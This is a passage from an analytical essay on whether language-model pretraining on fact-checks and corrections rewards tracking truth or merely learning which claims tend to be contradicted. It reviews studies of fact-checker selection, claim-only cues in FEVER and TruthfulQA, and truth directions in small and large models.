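Even this benefit disappears in the body of an article if the headline, N, has already announced the verdict. V is then certain given N, so H(V|C,N) and H(V|C,N,T) are both zero, and so is the difference between them. A model can predict "false" in the concluding paragraph by copying it from the headline.

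But the model also has to predict the headline. In "Claim that the Earth is flat is false", the claim comes before the verdict, so knowing the truth can still help predict the last word. If the headline starts with "False:", the truth can't help predict that word, because the claim hasn't appeared yet. However, knowing that the Earth is round can help predict "flat" in the claim that follows. Either way, the document rewards the knowledge once, and repeating the verdict later doesn't reward it again.

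### Grounds, replacements and later text

Predicting the rest of a correction can lower a model's loss much more than predicting the verdict. A two-way verdict adds at most 1 bit on average to the loss of a model that predicts it as well as possible, while a replacement that could be any of 1,000 equally likely numbers adds about 10. A headline such as "Correction to reference dose" shows that something was wrong, but not that the right figure is 420,000 nanograms. A model that can do the multiplication avoids most of those bits, but one that can tell only that the old figure was wrong avoids few of them.

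To predict the replacement given in a correction, a model needs the particular fact, and knowing whether the original claim is true or false is not enough. Training on replacements could therefore make a model more knowledgeable without giving it an internal representation of truth. A correction can also contain a wrong figure, as the first black plastic corrigendum did for intake. A model that had calculated the correct value would have had a higher loss there than one that predicted the printed figure.

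Much the same is true of the reasons judges give. Knowing that microbes need phosphorus, and that samples are hard to purify, would help a model predict "contamination" as a reason for rejecting arsenic life. But when judges are mistaken, their reasons are often mistaken or misleading too. Palmer reported finding no spiral organisms in more than a thousand specimens. A model that knew the organisms were common would have given that result a very low probability, unless it also knew why he had missed them.

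A dispute also affects text that never mentions it. Once antibiotics had cured ulcers in trials, doctors prescribed them, patients described getting better, and textbook writers changed their chapters. A model that knows antibiotics work can better predict all of this text. The patients' accounts depend on the facts more directly than any verdict does, because whether a patient recovers does not depend on what gastroenterologists believe about bacteria. Knowing the truth can therefore help a model predict what people will write even when the truth contradicts what everyone currently thinks.

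Truth can also carry over from one statement to the next within a document. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They checked this in articles where annotators had labelled each mention of an event as factual or not. About 2.1% of the mentions they kept were labelled "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be certain-false 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was about twice that, 0.09%. After one refuted statement, a model should therefore assign a higher probability to the next being refuted too. However, the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so this is better evidence that statements presented as false appear together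 than that false statements do.

### Memorising the verdicts instead

A model could also lower its loss by memorising each verdict separately. If "the Earth is flat" appears with "false" in thousands of documents, the model can predict the verdict in the next one without knowing any astronomy. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in pretraining text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, and attributed this to a form of memorising. So a correct answer about a famous dispute is poor evidence that the model worked it out.

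Memorising is much less useful when a verdict appears in only one document and the model trains on that document once. Training measures the loss on each batch of text before using that batch to change the parameters, so storing the verdict can't lower the loss already measured on it. It can lower the loss later only if another document depends on the verdict. To predict a verdict it has never seen, a model needs something that carries over from other claims. Knowledge of the truth and contradiction cues can both do this, so one-off verdicts favour both over memorising but don't determine which of them the model learns.

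One-off corrections also help only if the model has some way to work out the truth. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) distinguishes arbitrary facts, which a model cannot determine from the rest of its training data, from systematic ones such as the results of arithmetic. Under certain conditions, a well-calibrated model makes up arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of such facts that occur exactly once in its training data, even if that data contains no errors. A later paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of birthdays: Einstein's appears many times, while a less famous person's may appear only in an obituary. If a newspaper corrects the birthday in that obituary, a model has no way to anticipate the new date, whereas it could calculate the right answer to a multiplication the newspaper got wrong. One-off corrections therefore favour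 truth-tracking mainly for claims that are connected to other text or that the model can calculate.

The assumption that a model sees each document only once is also less accurate than it used to be. Developers mostly trained early large models on a single pass through the data, according to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026). Later studies found that repeating data brought diminishing returns beyond about four passes, but developers now repeat selected material more often. OLMo-3's developers capped repetition at four to seven passes, depending on the subject area, and Phi-4's developers reported gains from up to 12 passes over machine-written text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) studies the more extreme case of training repeatedly on the same data until performance nears its limit. If developers treat journals and fact-checks as high-quality text worth repeating, memorising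 could become a better strategy for the documents that contain the most careful verdicts.

How well a model remembers a fact doesn't depend only on how often the fact appeared in training, though. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a 1-billion-parameter model through training and found that it learned some facts that appeared one to ten times and forgot some that appeared more than a thousand times. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model one fact and then ten others. When they taught the later facts by repeating fixed statements, the model's accuracy on questions about the first fact fell to 8–9%. The model could still give the sentence stating that fact a higher probability than before it was taught the fact. That remaining increase might be enough to lower the loss when the model predicts a familiar verdict in familiar wording, even if the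 model could no longer answer a question about it.

### Whether training finds the truth

Lowering the loss is a reason for training to produce truth-tracking only if training can find it. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) describes the ideal case. With enough data, a flexible enough model and effective optimisation, the model's predictions approach the real probabilities of the next token. If hidden concepts c lie behind the text, then for a context x and next token y,

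p(y|x) = Σ p(y|c) p(c|x)

with the sum taken over all the possible concepts. The ideal predictor behaves as if it considered each possible state of affairs, weighted it by how likely the context makes it, and averaged the resulting predictions. If the truth of a claim is one of these hidden concepts, the predictions will reflect it.

But the formula works equally well if c is the writer's opinion. It also describes the model's predictions, which a network might compute without representing c in any form a researcher could read out. Real training also stops well short of the ideal. An improvement of 0.0004 bits per token competes for the model's limited capacity with grammar, formatting and thousands of other patterns that occur far more often.

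Defenders have a good reply to the objection that predicting corrections would require a model to learn too much. A model already needs medical facts to predict case reports, textbooks and drug labels, so it does not have to learn them just to predict medical corrections. Corrective text only has to reward comparing a claim with those stored facts, which is much less to learn. Ravfogel and colleagues found some evidence that training can produce this ability. In a toy setting, training led a model to separate true from false internally once doing so lowered the loss on later tokens.

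Herrmann and Levinstein make a broader comparison with evolution, which maximises genetic fitness and partly shaped humans, who track the truth in some domains as a by-product. The comparison makes it plausible that language models track the truth too, but doesn't show that it is likely in any given case. People are good at judging where a thrown stone will land, but much worse at questions where agreeing with their neighbours brought more benefit than being right.

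### Whether one truth guides all texts

Some writers suggest that the truth influences nearly everything people write, not only verdicts. The blogger nostalgebraist expressed this view in a September 2024 post, *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*, which contrasts a model's sense of "the latent actual truth that implicitly guides all training texts" with its sense of what a particular person would probably write.

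The post is mainly about why chatbots are overconfident and uses the phrase only in passing, but the reasoning around it supports the idea. nostalgebraist imagines a text in which a Princeton physics professor calls a certain numerical method the state of the art in an obscure field. A reader who has never heard of the method can infer that the professor will keep treating it as the best one, and that it probably is the best one. During training, each piece of text can contain new information about the world outside the text, and using that information helps the model predict what comes next. Because this happens repeatedly, models should learn to use such information everywhere.

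A commenter on the post questioned inferring the truth from the professor's statement, because it is hard to establish which method is best in a cutting-edge field and the professor may have an interest in promoting this one. nostalgebraist conceded the point but called it a flaw in the example, not the argument. The objection matters more for corrective text than nostalgebraist allowed. The professor's belief is enough to predict the rest of the professor's document. The truth becomes useful to the model only when someone with different interests writes about the same method, or when a result differs from what the professor expected. Corrections supply both, but an expert's own article seldom does, because the expert rarely stops midway to admit a mistake.

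Abram Demski takes an intermediate position in *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*. He argues that pretraining has something to do with truth, contrary to a common view, because the next token is real data about the world. In his view, pretrained models know a great deal but lack "handles" for telling us what they know. He proposes labelling training text with details such as author and date, so that users can specify what they are asking for. These labels would make it easier to ask what a doctor would have written in 1960, but they would not by themselves provide a way to ask what was true then, because no author label corresponds to the truth.

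Other writers doubt that the truth would stand out from everything else a model represents. Collin Burns, who helped develop Contrast-Consistent Search, expected an advanced model to contain only a few "truth-like" features, including its own view and the human one. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* replies that a model good at role-play could contain hundreds, one for each political or religious outlook, and that most of them might be wrong. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* likewise predicts that distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a simulated character will remain a problem.

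An older objection, noted in EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, is that human writing contains many falsehoods, so a model can predict it well without being truthful. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls language models "somewhat" truthful by default, but gives what it describes as a speculative argument that language modelling without modification is unlikely to produce truthful systems. It distinguishes falsehoods that models pick up by imitating people from mistakes in things like arithmetic, which are prediction failures that larger models should correct. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) defends models against linguists who think them deficient, but it too attributes their limitations to the fact that they "only" model language.

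These objections apply most directly to what a model writes. A model could represent the truth and still continue a conspiracy theorist's essay with falsehoods, because that is the best prediction. The argument from many viewpoints also applies to what the model represents internally. The best answer to it is that the truth affects people of every viewpoint. Doctors who blamed stress for ulcers and doctors who blamed bacteria would both have seen patients recover on antibiotics, so one fact helps predict what both groups wrote, while each group's theory mainly helps predict what its own members wrote. However, a widely shared opinion also helps predict what many people write. The truth improves on that prediction only if some of them recorded things that the shared opinion gave them no reason to expect.

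## The rival account: learning which claims tend to be contradicted

A model might predict what a fact-checker will write without knowing whether the claim is true. It would only have to recognise the kinds of claim that people dispute. The argument for this rival account has four steps:

1. People don't pick claims to check at random. They pick claims that look doubtful, could do harm or have spread widely.
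2. A claim's wording, topic and source therefore predict its verdict.
3. These contradiction cues are easier to learn than facts, because one cue applies to thousands of claims and one fact to only a few.
4. Training finds the cues first. Once a model uses them, knowing the truth would lower its loss only a little further.

There is good evidence that people check some kinds of claims more than others and that cues predict some of the verdicts. It is less clear that a capable model would learn only those cues.

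### How fact-checkers choose claims

Fact-checkers look for claims that may be wrong. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes how Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, and similar organisations use software to help monitor news, politics and social media. They also consider posts that Facebook and Instagram users have flagged as possible misinformation. They weigh the harm a misleading claim could do against the effort of checking it, according to *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021). The American site FactCheck.org pays particular attention to people prone to misleading statements, as *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) reports. Smart Politics (2011), a University of Minnesota blog, quotes a similar description of the site PolitiFact, which checks a statement when "we think that an elected official or talk show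 host is wrong".

Fact-checkers also leave some results unpublished. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* notes that this skews their published work towards clear-cut cases and towards claims they found false or misleading.

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) compared professional fact-checkers with two services on the social network X: Community Notes, in which volunteers write notes about posts, and Grok, a chatbot that users can ask whether a post is true.

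| Source of the verdicts | Share of verdicts that were "true" |
|---|---|
| 39 fact-checking organisations, 1995–2025 | 8% |
| PolitiFact ("True" or "Mostly True") | 11% |
| Snopes ("True" or "Mostly True") | 29% |
| Community Notes on posts that users had asked Grok about ("not misleading") | 27% |
| Grok, on the same set of posts | 51% |

Among the 26 organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share of true verdicts was 1.1%. The exception was Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or a no and gave true verdicts in 73.7% of its checks. So the low share elsewhere is probably due in large part to how organisations select and publish claims.

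A model can therefore predict most verdicts in fact-checks just by recognising that the text is a fact-check. If it always gives "true" a probability of 8%, its average loss on a two-way verdict (true or not) is 0.40 bits, and knowing the truth can't reduce the loss by more than that. Other corrective text is even more lopsided, since journals publish corrigenda only when they accept that something was wrong.

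However, when a fact-checker drops a story because the claim turned out to be true, her choice of what to publish depends on her findings, and so partly on the truth. This strengthens the link between a claim being false and its appearing in a fact-check, but it also makes the published verdicts easier to guess.

Wack and Warren's data also show that a post's topic can predict whether it is contradicted without predicting whether it is false. Grok judged 53% of the posts about crime and law true, and 55% of those about sports. Yet X displayed notes calling 3.7% of the crime posts misleading, and only 1.9% of the sports posts. A model that learned from those notes to distrust claims about crime would have learned mostly which topics interest the volunteers who write notes.

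A post's truth made a larger difference than its topic. X displayed such a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true, and posts judged false had the higher rate within every topic. Grok's verdicts are an imperfect measure of truth, since Grok may respond to the same cues as the volunteers. In a sample, a second model agreed with 84% of its "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Still, the pattern fits a premise of the truth-tracking argument, that false posts attract more contradiction than true posts on the same topic.

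### Predicting the verdict from the claim alone

If cues in a claim reveal its verdict, a classifier should be able to predict the verdict from the claim alone, without any evidence. The best-known demonstration uses FEVER, a 2018 dataset of short claims paired with sentences from Wikipedia. A system has to decide whether the sentences support the claim, refute it or contain too little information to tell.

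In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained the language model BERT on FEVER's claims without the evidence. It predicted the right label 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always choosing the same label. A leading system that also used the evidence was only about 8 points better. The people who wrote FEVER's false claims had altered existing ones, often by negating them. In the training set, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" and 90% of those of "yet to" were in refuted claims.

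BERT might also have learned some of the answers from Wikipedia during pretraining. Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler classifier twice to check how much outside knowledge helps. It scored 57.3% with word representations learned from other text and 54.1% with random ones, which contain no knowledge of the world. Most of the classifier's success therefore came from patterns in the claims.

*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that a later model, RoBERTa, reached 79.1% from the claim alone and 92.2% with the evidence when it had to choose only between "supported" and "refuted". According to the paper, the cues in FEVER are worse than those in datasets of naturally occurring claims, because they come from how people wrote the claims for the dataset. This limits what we can learn about pretraining from FEVER. Politicians and advertisers don't make false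 claims by adding "did not" to sentences from Wikipedia, so a model trained on real fact-checks would need to find other cues.

Newer datasets have cues as well. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) audited 14 of them with a simple classifier that used six features of a text, including its length, its number of negations and how much it hedged. Given a random made-up answer and a random accurate one from HaluEval QA, a test of whether models can spot made-up answers, the classifier ranked the two correctly 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was mainly because the made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. The six features still gave a clear signal in FEVER, but a weaker one in VitaminC, which was built to reduce such cues.

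Researchers now more often ask a large language model for a verdict on a claim without training it on the dataset's labels. The model then can't learn the dataset's quirks, so any success must come from pretraining or later general training. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, tested five Llama and Qwen models on equal numbers of supported and refuted claims from FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER. The models scored 61–64% from the claims alone and 76–82% with evidence. From the claims alone, the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, recognised 91% of the refuted claims but only 34% of the supported ones. It seems to have answered "refuted" when unsure, which would make sense if it had learned that fact-checks uphold few claims.

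On ClimateFEVER, a set of claims about the climate, the same models scored 72–83% when given only the claims. The detailed results imply that roughly seven in ten of these claims have the same label, so a model could have matched the lowest score by always giving that label.

Real political claims are harder to judge. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave models from 2024 and early 2025 thousands of claims that PolitiFact had checked, along with who made each one. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or decline. Standard models without web search had average F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of about 0.1 to 0.3. Random guessing would score about 0.17 if the six ratings were equally common. GPT-4o reached 0.90 when it was given summaries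 of PolitiFact's articles, but those summaries included the rating.

These results fit neither account well. The models had the wording, topic and source of each claim, and PolitiFact's articles were on the public web, yet cues, knowledge and memory gave them only limited accuracy. The six-point scale partly explains this, because the line between "Half True" and "Mostly True" depends on an editor's judgement. An earlier study by Hoes and colleagues found that GPT-3 was right nearly 70% of the time when it only had to choose between true and false.

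Some models also give no verdict on many claims. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), which used 61,514 fact-checked claims in several languages, Llama 3.1 70B gave no verdict on 26% and was 55% accurate, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave no verdict on 10% and was 64% accurate. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 labelled nearly half of the claims in its test "Not Enough Evidence". A model's score on such a test therefore depends partly on how often it guesses instead of giving no verdict.

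### Imitative falsehoods

A model can also give a false answer because people often repeat it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an *imitative falsehood* if it has a high probability in the text the model learned from. Unlike mistakes in arithmetic, these falsehoods should become more common as a model gets better at predicting its training text.

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, on subjects including health, law and superstition. An answer counts as truthful if it avoids stating anything false, so "No comment" passes. The best model tested in 2021, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative.

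Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Small models did better partly because they gave more uninformative answers, which count as truthful. Lin and colleagues had also discarded many questions that the largest GPT-3 answered correctly, which may also have contributed to the difference. But another family of models, GPT-Neo/J, showed the same trend even though the questions had not been filtered using its answers. In a control experiment, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these questions, so the form of the questions does not explain why they did worse on the originals.

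The web contains plenty of articles debunking the mirror superstition, but they did not stop GPT-3 from repeating it. This is discouraging evidence about the effect of corrective text, but it is limited because TruthfulQA tests only what a model writes in reply to a plain question. GPT-3 might still have correctly predicted "false" in a fact-check about broken mirrors.

Scores have risen since then, but it has become less clear what they measure. Critics showed that a program could often find the right answer in the original multiple-choice version without the question, for example by picking the odd one out. In response, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) introduced a revised version with one correct and one incorrect answer to each question. Namjoo and colleagues report that current models come close to the human score on this version, but their own six-feature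 classifier picked out correct answers with 68.9% accuracy without the questions. A small language model that Chandak and colleagues trained on the answers alone reached 83%, though it may have drawn on some facts it had already learned.

The number of negations was the most useful of the six features, and without it accuracy fell to 62.5%. This makes sense for a test about misconceptions, where the right answer is often "No, that doesn't happen." But a model could then improve its score by learning to sound like a debunker. A high score on TruthfulQA is therefore weak evidence that a model has moved from imitating people to tracking the truth.

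### Sober falsehoods and strange truths

Cues can't explain how a model gets a claim right when the claim's appearance is misleading or uninformative. The wrong reference dose in the black plastic study looked just like a correct one. Cues also don't help with statements generated by rule, such as those placing cities in countries, because the true and false ones have the same form. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 99.5 out of 100 at separating true from false statements about cities like these, without looking anything up. It may have relied on which names tend to appear together in text, but that is knowledge about particular cities, which no general cue provides.

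GPT-4.1 did less well on real claims that fact-checkers had examined, scoring 76.7 on AVeriTeC and 62.8 on X-Fact, a multilingual dataset. These scores depend partly on each dataset's mix of true and false claims, so we can't compare them exactly. But they suggest that models know least about the sort of claim that corrective text discusses, so cues could influence their judgments most there.

A model also doesn't have to choose between cues and facts. The best predictor would combine them, treating the cue as a starting estimate and revising it with whatever else it knows:

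odds that the claim is false = odds given the cue × strength of the other evidence

Here the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the claim were false than if it were true. Suppose that 19 in 20 claims that look like health rumours are false, so the odds that such a claim is false are 19 to 1. For "Antibiotics can cure stomach ulcers", a model trained on modern medical text might have evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if the claim is true. The odds become 19 to 1,000, and the model gives the claim a 98% chance of being true even though it looks like a rumour. For a similar but obscure claim, the evidence might be only twice as likely if the claim is true. The odds that it is false are then 9.5 to 1, and the model rejects it even if it is true.

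On this view, the same model's answers would track the truth on well-documented questions, but on obscure ones they would depend on how closely a claim resembles those that tend to be contradicted. This is a problem for anyone hoping to learn something new from a model, because the questions people can't answer themselves are often those with little written evidence.

### A test with matched claims

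Researchers can vary a claim's truth and its appearance separately to find out how much a model relies on each. In this illustration, the claims in each row match in topic and wording but differ in truth.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds ordinary | Mercury is closer to the Sun than Mars | Mars is closer to the Sun than Mercury |
| Sounds strange | A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury | A day on Mars lasts longer than a year on Mars |

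A model that relies on how a claim sounds gives the same answer to both claims in a row, so it gets half of them right. A model that tracks the truth gives different answers to the two claims in each row, however strange they sound. Over many such sets, the average difference in the model's answers between true and false claims measures the effect of truth, and the average difference between ordinary and strange claims measures the effect of cues.

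Astronomers have settled all four claims, so the test doesn't separate truth from accepted opinion. Separating them would require claims that experts got wrong or haven't settled, such as study findings that nobody has tried to replicate.

Several studies have used parts of this design. Schuster and colleagues built a symmetric version of FEVER in which each claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so cues in the claim alone can't predict the label. BERT, trained on the original data with evidence, fell from 86.2% accuracy on ordinary FEVER pairs to 58.3% on newly written ones. The drop showed how little BERT had used the evidence, but it didn't measure BERT's knowledge of the world.

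*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) applies the idea to a model's internal activations. It uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting one sentence's activations from the other's removes most of the effect of topic and wording. Changing a content word also avoids the negations that were such strong clues to the label in FEVER.

Namjoo and colleagues ran the most direct test of misleading cues. They had a language model write 131 questions about misconceptions, each with a true and a false answer. They told it to reverse the usual cues by making the false answers longer and hedged, with a negation at the start, and the true ones bare assertions. A second model and then a person checked which answers were true. For each of nine language models, they trained a classifier on the model's internal representations of TruthfulQA answers. On the reversed questions,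 five of the nine classifiers picked the true answer less than half the time. The one for Llama 3.2 3B picked it 26.7% of the time, compared with 63.4% on a second set, for which they had told the writing model to answer naturally.

Namjoo and colleagues also trained the classifiers on a version of TruthfulQA from which they had removed the answer pairs with the strongest cues. Llama's score on the reversed questions rose to 45.0%, and that of another model, ModernBERT, rose from 61.8% to 73.3%. Seven of the nine classifiers now scored above 50%, although with only 131 questions some of those scores could be luck. The language models themselves had not changed. Their representations contained information about both appearance and truth, and the training examples affected which of the two a classifier learned to detect. A language model trained on corrective text could likewise learn to detect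 appearance rather than truth if most of the refuted claims in the text look doubtful.

Cues may also compete with knowledge during pretraining. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested saved copies of two families of open models from different points in training. They first showed each copy examples whose truth matched how they sounded, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labelled false. These examples fit two rules equally well, "say whether it is true" and "say whether it sounds true". To find out which rule each copy followed, they then asked it about 287 surprising truths and 277 common misconceptions, such as "Frogs are reptiles", where the two rules give different answers.

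The models switched back and forth between the two rules, even late in training, rather than moving steadily from the second to the first. Their scores on standard tests stayed stable throughout. A model that fails this test at one point may therefore still have learned that frogs are amphibians. Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow patterns learned early compete with more general ones for a model's limited capacity, and that the latest training text may determine which the model follows. This supports the claim that models learn cues first, but counts against the claim that they learn nothing deeper. Across the tests, larger models followed the deeper rule more often. In one experiment, Wen and colleagues also steered a model towards either kind of rule by choosing its training text, though they tried this only with simple arithmetic and not with true and false claims.

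## What small models learn from mixed true and false text

Nobody knows which of the billions of claims in real pretraining text are true, and the false ones often look different from the true ones. Researchers can avoid both problems by writing the training text themselves and training small models on it from scratch. Ravfogel and colleagues did this to explain how a model could form a *truth direction*, a direction in its internal activations that separates true statements from false ones. Krestnikov (2026) asked when a model gives correct solutions more probability than wrong ones, in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* and its later revision, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*.

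### Texts of four tokens

In the simplest experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, every text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. An example is "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Each subject has one correct attribute. For each text, a program sets a variable, T, to true with probability ρ. If T is true, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the program picks both at random from the full list of attributes. The model is trained on the four tokens without being given T.

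A model that has memorised the correct attributes can infer T from the first half of the text. After "capital of France, Paris" it should predict a correct second attribute, but after "capital of France, Rome" the second could be any attribute. Here the truth of one claim helps the model predict the next claim, whereas in corrective text it would help predict a verdict.

We can calculate how much this helps. Let A be the number of attributes. A model that ignores the first half does best by giving the correct second attribute probability ρ + (1 − ρ)/A and each wrong one (1 − ρ)/A. A model that uses T has no loss on the second attribute of a true text and a loss of log₂ A bits on that of a false one, for an average of (1 − ρ) log₂ A. As A grows, the difference between the two models' average losses approaches H(ρ), the entropy of the coin flip. That is 1 bit per text when half the texts are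 true, 0.72 bits when 80% are, and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The formula generously assumes that the model remembers every correct attribute, that the first half of the text always reveals T, and that the two halves are always both correct or both random. Neighbouring claims in real text agree less reliably. If half of all claims were true, and each matched the previous one in being true or false three times in four, knowing whether one claim was true would save only 0.19 bits in predicting whether the next was true.

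### How a one-layer network spots a mismatch

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a network small enough to analyse in detail. It has one attention layer, which averages information from the tokens so far, and a normalisation step, which rescales every internal vector to the same length. After training, each subject adds its correct attribute to the average and subtracts itself. Each attribute likewise adds the subject it belongs to and subtracts itself.

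In a true text these contributions cancel, because "capital of France" contributes *plus Paris, minus France* and "Paris" contributes *plus France, minus Paris*. If the attribute is "Rome" instead, the total is *plus Paris, minus France, plus Italy, minus Rome*. Nothing cancels, so the internal vector is longer after a false claim than after a true one.

Rescaling turns this difference in length into a truth direction. Suppose the vector also has a fixed part of size 1, the same in every text. With nothing left over, the vector has length 1 and the fixed part stays at 1. With four leftovers of size 1, the vector has length √5, and rescaling shrinks the fixed part to about 0.45. A threshold on that part then separates true texts from false ones. Rescaling also weakens the signal for the correct second attribute when the first attribute is false, so the model spreads its probability more widely,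 which lowers its loss. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without rescaling, no linear classifier could separate true from false at the first attribute in this network.

The network compares the attribute it predicted with the one it read, and the prediction comes entirely from its training text. "True" here means the attribute that appeared most often with the subject, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. If most sentences about broken mirrors mentioned seven years of bad luck, the same circuit would predict bad luck and treat the correct answer as a mismatch. A truth direction that formed this way would be reliable only where the most common statement is also the right one.

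### Memory first, truth later

A second version of the network learned all its parameters, including how it represents each word, from texts about 512 subjects. Of these texts, 99% were true. Within the first 1,000 batches of 128 texts, the network memorised the correct attributes and predicted them confidently even in false texts. Much later, after about 7,500 batches (nearly a million texts), a classifier could suddenly tell from the network's activations whether a text was true. At about the same time, the network became less confident of the correct attribute when a text began with a false statement.

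The direction appeared later when false texts were rarer, but it still formed when only one text in a thousand was false. When every text was true, networks that learned their own attention pattern never developed it, because they learned to ignore the first half of the text. In this setting, telling true from false helps a model only if some of its training text is false, and the model can do it only for facts it has already memorised.

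Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same two phases in transformers of two to nine layers that they trained on ordinary English sentences, such as statements about where people work. However, they trained each model on only one kind of fact. They left open whether a direction that separates true from false statements about workplaces would also work for statements about languages or birthplaces.

### Signs of the same thing in large models

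Large pretrained models behave partly as the theory predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B sentences about which languages people speak. The model was less than a quarter as likely to complete a third sentence correctly after two false sentences as after two true ones. They then subtracted the model's average activations on false sentences from its average activations on true ones, and added three times the difference to its activations. This tended to raise the probability of the correct completion even after false sentences, so the model uses this direction in its activations when it produces text.

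They also tested saved copies of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from different points in its training. Each test statement followed other statements that were either all true or all false. The classifier's score below is the chance that it ranks a true context above a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how much less certain the model's prediction of the final word was after false statements than after true ones, measured as a difference in entropy.

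| Training step | Correct word ranked first | Classifier's score | Extra uncertainty after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The reaction to false context kept growing after memorisation had slowed, which fits the idea of a second phase. But it began long before memorisation was complete, and nothing changed abruptly. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. They found no sign that normalisation creates the truth direction in Pythia, where the direction emerges gradually over many layers. The small network therefore shows one way a truth direction could form, but large models may well form theirs differently.

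### Do false claims keep company?

The theory also depends on the assumption that false statements appear near other false statements in real text, which Ravfogel and colleagues call the *truth co-occurrence hypothesis*. Their evidence is that pairs of event mentions labelled "certainly false" appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict.

But those labels record what an article presents as having happened, not which claims are false. The labels come from *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024). In one of its examples, a driver brakes but can't stop in time, so the event "stop" is labelled certainly false even if the sentence is accurate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MAVEN*, took the texts from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles about events, nearly a third of them military conflicts, although Ravfogel and colleagues describe the texts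 as news reports. An article about a concert tour with several cancelled dates would contain a cluster of "certainly false" labels without making any false statements.

The effect would be small even if the labels did mark false claims. After one certainly false mention, the chance that another mention from the same article is also certainly false rises from 2.1% to about 4.3%. Knowing one mention's label would reduce uncertainty about another's by roughly 0.0003 bits, compared with the 0.08 bits available in the four-token texts. However, a model could learn from many earlier mentions in a whole article, and Wikipedia is a poor place to look for clusters of false claims. A site that promotes one conspiracy theory probably promotes others. The hypothesis is plausible for the web as a whole, but these figures don't test it.

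Pages that list myths fit the theory less well than their many falsehoods might suggest, because they normally follow each myth with a correction, so true and false statements alternate. A model that assumed the whole page was false would predict the corrections badly. It would do better to track which statements the page quotes and which it asserts, and the headings "Myth" and "Fact" show this without any knowledge of the subject. Knowing the truth helps more on a page without such headings, such as a list of popular beliefs that gives its verdicts only at the end, because if the first three beliefs are false, the fourth probably is too.

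A page that debunks myths also repeats them. The one-layer network of Ravfogel and colleagues stores only associations between subjects and attributes, so every debunking that repeats that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck strengthens that association. Unlike a larger model, the network cannot take account of the word "myth".

### Personas, the earlier idea

The idea that models learn about truth from what tends to appear alongside it goes back to Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They proposed that truthful sources resemble each other in style and in many of their beliefs, so a model can group them into a truthful *persona* and expect a source that is right about vaccines to be right about the climate. To test this, they simulated authors who write equations with invented operators. Each operator had two meanings,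 one of which the researchers labelled "true" at random. When some authors used the true meanings almost everywhere, the model expected a consistently truthful author to use the true meaning of an operator that it had never seen that author use. When each author was truthful about a different set of operators, the model showed no clear pattern. Because the labels were random, the model can only have learned which authors agree with one another, and "truthful" was the researchers' name for one of those groups.

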